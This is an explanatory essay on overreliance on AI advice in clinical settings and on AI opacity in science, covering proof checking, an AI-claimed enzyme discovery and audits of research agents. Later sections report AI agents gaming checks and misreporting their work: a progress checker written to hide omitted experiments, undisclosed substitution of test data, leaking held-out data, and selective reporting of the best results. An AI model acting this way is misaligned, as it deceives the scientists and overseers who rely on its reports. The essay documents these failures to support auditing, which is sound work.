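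People tended to dislike the most effective designs, finding them frustrating or complicated. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. If a hospital adopted them, the doctors it most wanted to slow down might therefore benefit least.

A later test of language model output was less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 members of the public reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging a draft, each participant answered questions about the plan's assumptions, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither.

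People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who answered questions about changed steps, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add them. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with worse judgments. People who answered them had 0.45 times the odds of judging a draft correctly compared with people who got no questions. If people with no questions were right 60% of the time, those who answered questions about assumptions would be right about 40% of the time. People rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most flawed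 drafts.

*Who Does What?* (2026) cites other work in which forced reflection may have made automation bias worse. People may feel they have examined an answer once they have responded to a question about it.

The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* wrote down their own answer first, then judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. They still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the model was wrong, although both steps should have protected them from overreliance. Every physician followed this procedure, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers they would have given up without it.

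### What training has and hasn't shown

Hospitals can offer AI training more easily than they can redesign their software, and one trial seems to show that such training works well. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan completed AI training and then diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, compared with 2 points in Goh and colleagues' trial, where physicians hadn't received such training.

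Both groups in Pakistan had taken the training, so the 27.5-point difference between them measures the effect of access to a model, not of training. Comparing the results with Goh and colleagues' trial doesn't isolate the effect of training either. Without a model, the American physicians in that trial already scored far higher than the Pakistani ones, so they had much less room to improve. The trained physicians with access to the model also scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so in many cases they still failed to get its best answer.

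In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Students in both groups reported being influenced more by the chatbot than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that it had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had improved.

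To find out whether training reduces overreliance, researchers would have to train a random half of a group of doctors and then show all of them the same mixture of right and wrong advice. They would need to include right advice because training that only warned about errors could make doctors reject good advice too.

### Interrupting only when something looks wrong

A model can also review a clinician's plan in the background and interrupt only if it finds a problem. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested such a tool with OpenAI in the earlier Kenyan study of about 40,000 visits (Korom et al., 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The tool showed a green, yellow or red signal as clinicians filled in the patient's record, and they had to view red warnings before continuing.

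Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. These are relative reductions, so if 20 of every 100 visits had a diagnostic error without the tool, about 17 would have one with it. Patient outcomes didn't differ significantly in the study, and the later randomized trial of a nearly identical tool didn't show a benefit for patients either. OpenAI supplied the model and its employees co-wrote the study, so the company had an interest in the result.

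These error reductions show that the tool helped clinicians catch their own mistakes, but not whether clinicians relied on it too much, which depends on how well they caught the tool's mistakes. The design should reduce overreliance, because clinicians make their own plan and see fewer suggestions they could follow without thinking. But clinicians may come to treat a green signal as approval, and in the older prescribing experiment, people made more errors when warnings were false or missing.

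*Who Does What?* notes that physicians who see too many warnings can develop alert fatigue and stop paying attention to them. This could be one reason why clinicians in the randomized trial rarely followed even the most serious warnings in full.

### Layouts other than chat

The format of the advice may affect how carefully clinicians read it. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases and asked them about different designs. In a chat, clinicians described the case in detail but then scanned the model's reply for one fact that confirmed what they thought. They engaged more when they had to write the model a formal clinical note, as they would for a specialist. They were also more critical when a visual layout showed the model's reasoning in a form they could inspect and compare.

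The study was small and didn't measure whether any layout helped clinicians reject wrong answers. Its most useful finding may be that clinicians disliked probabilities and layered menus. A developer might do better to express uncertainty with a short phrase than with "73%", and shouldn't hide the evidence behind several clicks.

### What a hospital can change

A hospital can limit a model to tasks it does well. This reduces the number of wrong answers doctors see, though it doesn't make them more critical. If doctors follow 60% of wrong answers, cutting the model's error rate from 10% to 5% prevents as much harm as halving their overreliance to 30%.

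Test cases with planted false advice can measure overreliance directly. Airport security similarly shows X-ray screeners images of fake weapons. A hospital shouldn't put false advice into a real patient's record, but it can build practice cases from old ones and tell doctors afterward which answers were wrong. Results for one doctor will be imprecise. If she follows 6 of 20 wrong answers, her true rate could be from about 12% to 54%, so the hospital should combine results across a department.

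Records of how often doctors override the model are easier to collect. They can't measure overreliance by themselves, but a hospital that also knows the model's error rate from an audit can calculate a minimum:

overreliance ≥ 1 − (share of answers rejected / share of answers that are wrong)

If 5% of answers are wrong and doctors reject 1% of all answers, they follow at least 80% of the wrong ones. The share is higher if some of the answers they rejected were right. If they reject more than 5%, we can't tell from these rates how many wrong answers they follow, because they could be rejecting all of them or none.

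A hospital can also name the person responsible for each decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* lists avoiding responsibility as one possible cause of overreliance. Having something at stake may reduce overreliance, as higher rewards did in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. But if the hospital punishes doctors only when they override good advice, it will encourage the defensive medicine that Amann and colleagues worry about. Naming a responsible doctor will also only assign blame unless that doctor has enough time to check the advice.

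### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help people reject wrong advice.

| Remedy | Evidence | Could it increase underreliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signals | A randomized trial with physicians and planted errors | Yes, if good advice often gets a red light |
| Forced reflection | Worked with older AI, but no clear benefit in a later test with a language model | Possibly, but the later test found no significant increase |
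| Honest uncertainty | Experiments on how people judge a model's answers | Yes, if the model is too doubtful |
| Judging first | A randomized trial with physicians but no planted errors | Probably, because doctors may stick with their first answer |
| Interrupting only for problems | Large studies of clinicians' own errors | Yes, if too many warnings make clinicians ignore them |
| Training | Trials in which everybody had the training | Yes, if it teaches only suspicion |
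| Hospital rules | Mostly indirect | Depends on what the hospital punishes |
| Layouts other than chat | Observation of 12 clinicians | Unknown |

Even for warning signals, the evidence here is only one small trial. The trial combined benchmark accuracy with a traffic light, so either could have produced the gain.

The last column becomes more important as models improve. A model that is wrong 5% of the time gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. If rejecting a right answer does as much harm as following a wrong one, a remedy that makes doctors reject an extra 1% of right answers must also make them reject an extra 19% of wrong ones to break even. If following a wrong answer does ten times as much harm, they need to reject only about an extra 2% of wrong ones. A hospital could therefore use strong warnings for chemotherapy doses and few or none for drafts of routine letters.

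## Does science need to understand how a model got its result?

A doctor often has only minutes to decide whether to follow a model's advice, but a scientist can usually spend months testing a model's result, and other scientists can test it again. Some philosophers therefore think that scientists can use models without knowing how the models reach their results. Others object that scientists want to understand the world, and that an unexplained result may not help them do so.

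### What philosophers mean by opacity

The debate began with computer simulations. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly everything that bears on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if, being human, she could never know them all. A climate simulation is essentially opaque because nobody lives long enough to follow its trillions of steps. A language model is opaque for the same reason, and its individual steps are also hard to interpret.

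In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) separates three things that a person might know about a program:

- functional transparency: what algorithm it follows
- structural transparency: how the code carries out that algorithm
- run transparency: what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and hardware.

The code that runs an open language model is fairly short, and a programmer can read it. But it mostly describes how to multiply numbers, and the methods the model learned are in those numbers, so the programmer still lacks functional transparency. An agent's log gives some run transparency, because it records which experiments the agent ran and on what data.

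Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that "link uncertainty", rather than opacity, is usually what limits understanding. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. For example, a network that classifies skin lesions can help doctors understand which ones are dangerous, because research has long connected a lesion's appearance with cancer. A similarly opaque network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs explains little about orientation, because hardly any independent evidence supported its developers' theory of why it worked.

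Sullivan accepts that a model is too opaque if nobody knows even roughly what it responds to. The pneumonia models show why this matters, because someone had to read the asthma rule to see that it reflected the effect of intensive care.

Duede (2023), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, thinks opacity is harmless when a model only suggests what to test. In one of his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict a property of knots, called the signature, from measurements of their geometry. Its success suggested a connection nobody had noticed, and the mathematicians worked out which measurements mattered most. They guessed a formula, found counterexamples, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody has to trust the network to believe the theorem.

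This argument holds only if somebody tests the suggestion without relying on the model. It is much less reassuring when one agent proposes a hypothesis, runs the experiment and writes the paper.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics should suit Duede's argument best, because people can check a proof wherever it came from. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann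 hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when the manuscripts came out.

Many, but not all, of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. An author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, a reader has to trust the kernel but not the model that wrote the proof.

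The kernel doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one that mathematicians had in mind. A theorem that begins "for every even prime number greater than 2" is true whatever it goes on to claim, because there are no such numbers. A long definition can hide a similar contradiction. Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0, and 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that looks familiar may mean something different in such cases. An author can also add the hard part of a proof as an extra axiom, although Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses. A mathematician therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof but can be long in a new area of research.

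The proofs without a Lean version need expert readers. OpenAI says some of these results could contain errors, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review for an earlier set of research problems. The number of failed attempts also matters. Suppose a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the rest. It then produces 185 wrong proofs and 300 right ones, so 38% of its convincing proofs are wrong. OpenAI's real error rate may be far lower. The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether a proof that Lean has checked is correct.

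A proof can also be correct without showing where its ideas came from. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each came with a formal proof. According to Scientific American, experts who read OpenAI's paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. Lean, the software that checked the proofs, could not detect this. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

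Disclosing more about how a model was run would help settle such disputes. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power used for the October manuscripts, but International Business Times reports that the company didn't name the model or publish the prompts.

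More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, a top honor in mathematics, warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that another group asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI and called for a science centered on human understanding.

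Mathematicians mostly want to understand the mathematics, and an account of the model's internal computation wouldn't give them that. They would need a proof whose main ideas a person can follow and use elsewhere. A Lean proof may not be enough, because someone can confirm each small step and still not see why the theorem is true.

### Where did the enzyme idea come from?

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so scientists have to test a model's suggestions in the laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude had made with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme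 and chose 20 for a closer look.

One agent noticed a series of short, repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

The evidence for the repeats doesn't depend on understanding how the agents found them, because other biologists can look at the same DNA. Finding out what the system does requires experiments. Anthropic says this is still unknown, though early experiments suggest that scientists could program the system, as they can CRISPR. Other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them.

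The origin of the idea is harder to establish. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist questioned whether Claude made the discovery independently. He said he and his colleagues had already told Claude about their own work, and that the announced finding matched it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies of the enzyme itself, but said Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeats and the extra protein.

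Claude could have learned of the pattern from the Copenhagen team's conversations, if they were in its training data, or it could have found the pattern in the DNA by itself. The result would look the same either way. Independent discovery is plausible, since Anthropic's chief executive said that a team at Stanford had separately described a similar but distinct system. The agents' logs could show how one of them found the repeats, but not whether something Claude learned in training made it look there. A record of the training data would be better evidence. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen team's conversations.

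The repeats exist wherever the idea came from, but its origin affects who deserves credit and how much the discovery shows about what AI can do by itself. It also affects how strong the evidence is for interpreting the repeats as part of a larger system. Claude's agreement with the Copenhagen team counts as confirmation only if Claude reached that interpretation independently, rather than getting it from them.

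### Agents that do the whole study

In the enzyme search, people carried out the laboratory experiments. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on entire studies. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

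The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and did all of the engineering, except for one software bug that people had to fix. But the original researchers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One had set aside 42 hours to explore ideas but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals for detecting when a model's data had changed. When those didn't work, it concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

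AI reviewers also warned the agents, raising many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the graders could find the faults without knowing how Claude worked, because the weak reasoning was visible in the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also searched the agents' code and records and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion look stronger.

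### Faults that a paper can hide

Other faults don't show in the paper. A common one is to score several versions of a method on the test data, which researchers are supposed to keep aside for a final check, and report only the best result. If 20 nearly identical versions average 70%, and chance moves each score by about 1.5 points, the best of them will typically score about 73%. If the paper reports only the 73%, the apparent improvement is due to chance.

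Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two automated research systems for this fault. They had each system choose from sets of five candidate experiments. In the ordinary sets, the candidate with the best scores in training and validation (the checks made during development) also had the best test score. The researchers then reversed only the test scores. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

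| Candidate the system chose | Ordinary test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in development | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best in development | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst in development | 0.0% | 49.0% |

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so a valid method could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs. The code showed that it had replaced the data with an easier set of its own or used only part of the data, rather than looking at the test answers. The final papers sometimes didn't mention the change. *Beyond the Text* (2026) lists the same fault, undisclosed synthetic data, among the mismatches that auditors should look for.

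Luo and colleagues then had a language model check such projects for four kinds of fault, with the fault in question present in half of them. From the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. The comparison partly favors the logs and code because the researchers planted some of the faults themselves. To create leaks of test data, for example, they edited the code and logs, so a reader of the paper had little chance of noticing. But they didn't report planting cases of selection by test score, and accuracy for that fault also rose, from 53.5% to 70%.

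These systems used models that are now old, but newer agents have similar problems. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, using directions that scientists had proposed. Of the 135 papers the agents wrote, 114 failed an integrity check of the paper, code and logs. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 23 the agent had used held-out data during development. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program to check its progress against that schedule, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete despite the omission.

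Claude Opus 4.8 failed this check on all 15 papers, although Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresentation in their runs with the same model. The two findings are compatible because Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to make results more impressive, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any violation, even a careless one.

Carelessness seems to explain many of the failures. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, a paper might give a method's accuracy as 91% when that figure came from another dataset. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of such errors. They wrote a program that also checks each number's context. People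 could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were traceable too.

Selective reporting can be hard to excuse as carelessness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Owen in which agents trained many near-identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their records showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

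Agents can also misread their own results partway through a project. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' interpretations of their experiments with the logged results. In one task, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results they believed were improvements, only 16% beat their previous best, but the agents built on 91%. In a chip design task, 29% of supposed improvements were real. The final paper might describe each step accurately and still rely on improvements that weren't real.

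Journals can therefore learn much more from an agent's code and logs than from its paper. They can find that a number came from the wrong run without examining the model's internal computation.

### Illusions of understanding

Scientists may not look for such faults if they think they already understand the result. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, and they describe three illusions of understanding.

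The illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something better than one does. A scientist whose model predicts which patients respond to a drug, with a fluent account of why, might come to feel that she knows the mechanism. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations similarly raised people's confidence, but the participants were not scientists judging research, so the effect on experts may be smaller.

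The illusion of exploratory breadth makes a scientist think she is considering every testable hypothesis when she is considering only those that AI can test. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers and found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research. This is a correlation, which may arise because AI is most useful in fields with plenty of data. Agents can also narrow a search in ways that are harder to see. When Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory to choose among 20 test datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. A scientist who saw only those four datasets might assume that the agent had compared all 20.

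A scientist under the illusion of objectivity believes that an AI tool has no point of view, although its training data and developers have shaped it. Automated judges are an example. Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to grade all the papers, including those it had written itself, and it gave its own the highest pass rate. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company, twice as many passed. The two judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so GPT-6 Astra's lead may be deserved, but the number of papers that failed (114 of 135) depends on which model judged them.

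Most of this evidence shows that AI creates the conditions for the illusions, but doesn't measure what scientists believe. Psychologists test for the illusion of explanatory depth by asking people to rate their understanding of something, explain it in detail, and then rate their understanding again. The second rating is usually lower. Researchers could run this test on scientists, giving half of them an AI's account of a finding and the other half the raw results, and see whose ratings drop further.

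### Instruments that few users understand

A common reply to Messeri and Crockett is that scientists have always relied on instruments they don't understand. Most biologists who use an electron microscope couldn't build one or derive the physics behind it. When Galileo reported moons around Jupiter in 1610, nobody had a good theory of how his telescope worked. People could test it on distant buildings they knew, but some critics said it gave false images of the sky even though it worked on Earth. Hospitals face the same question of whether test results carry over when they use a model on patients unlike those in its tests.

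Hacking (1983) argues in *Representing and Intervening* that scientists are right to believe their microscopes partly because instruments that depend on different physics show the same structures in a cell. It would be a strange coincidence if they all produced the same false image. Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence, because they may have learned from much of the same text. A laboratory experiment or Lean's kernel is a more independent check.

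The reply works well for AI built for a narrow task. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is about as opaque as other large networks. But its developers could test it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, and it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Biologists can use it much like a microscope, as long as they remember which kinds of protein it predicts poorly.

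An agent that chooses its own experiments is harder to treat this way, because a new question has no set of known answers to compare its work with. Scientists therefore have to check its work one study at a time, and they may not be able to keep up. Kirgis and colleagues graded papers on only two questions, partly because each review took experts days, whereas Lee and colleagues' fastest agent typically finished a paper in about three hours.
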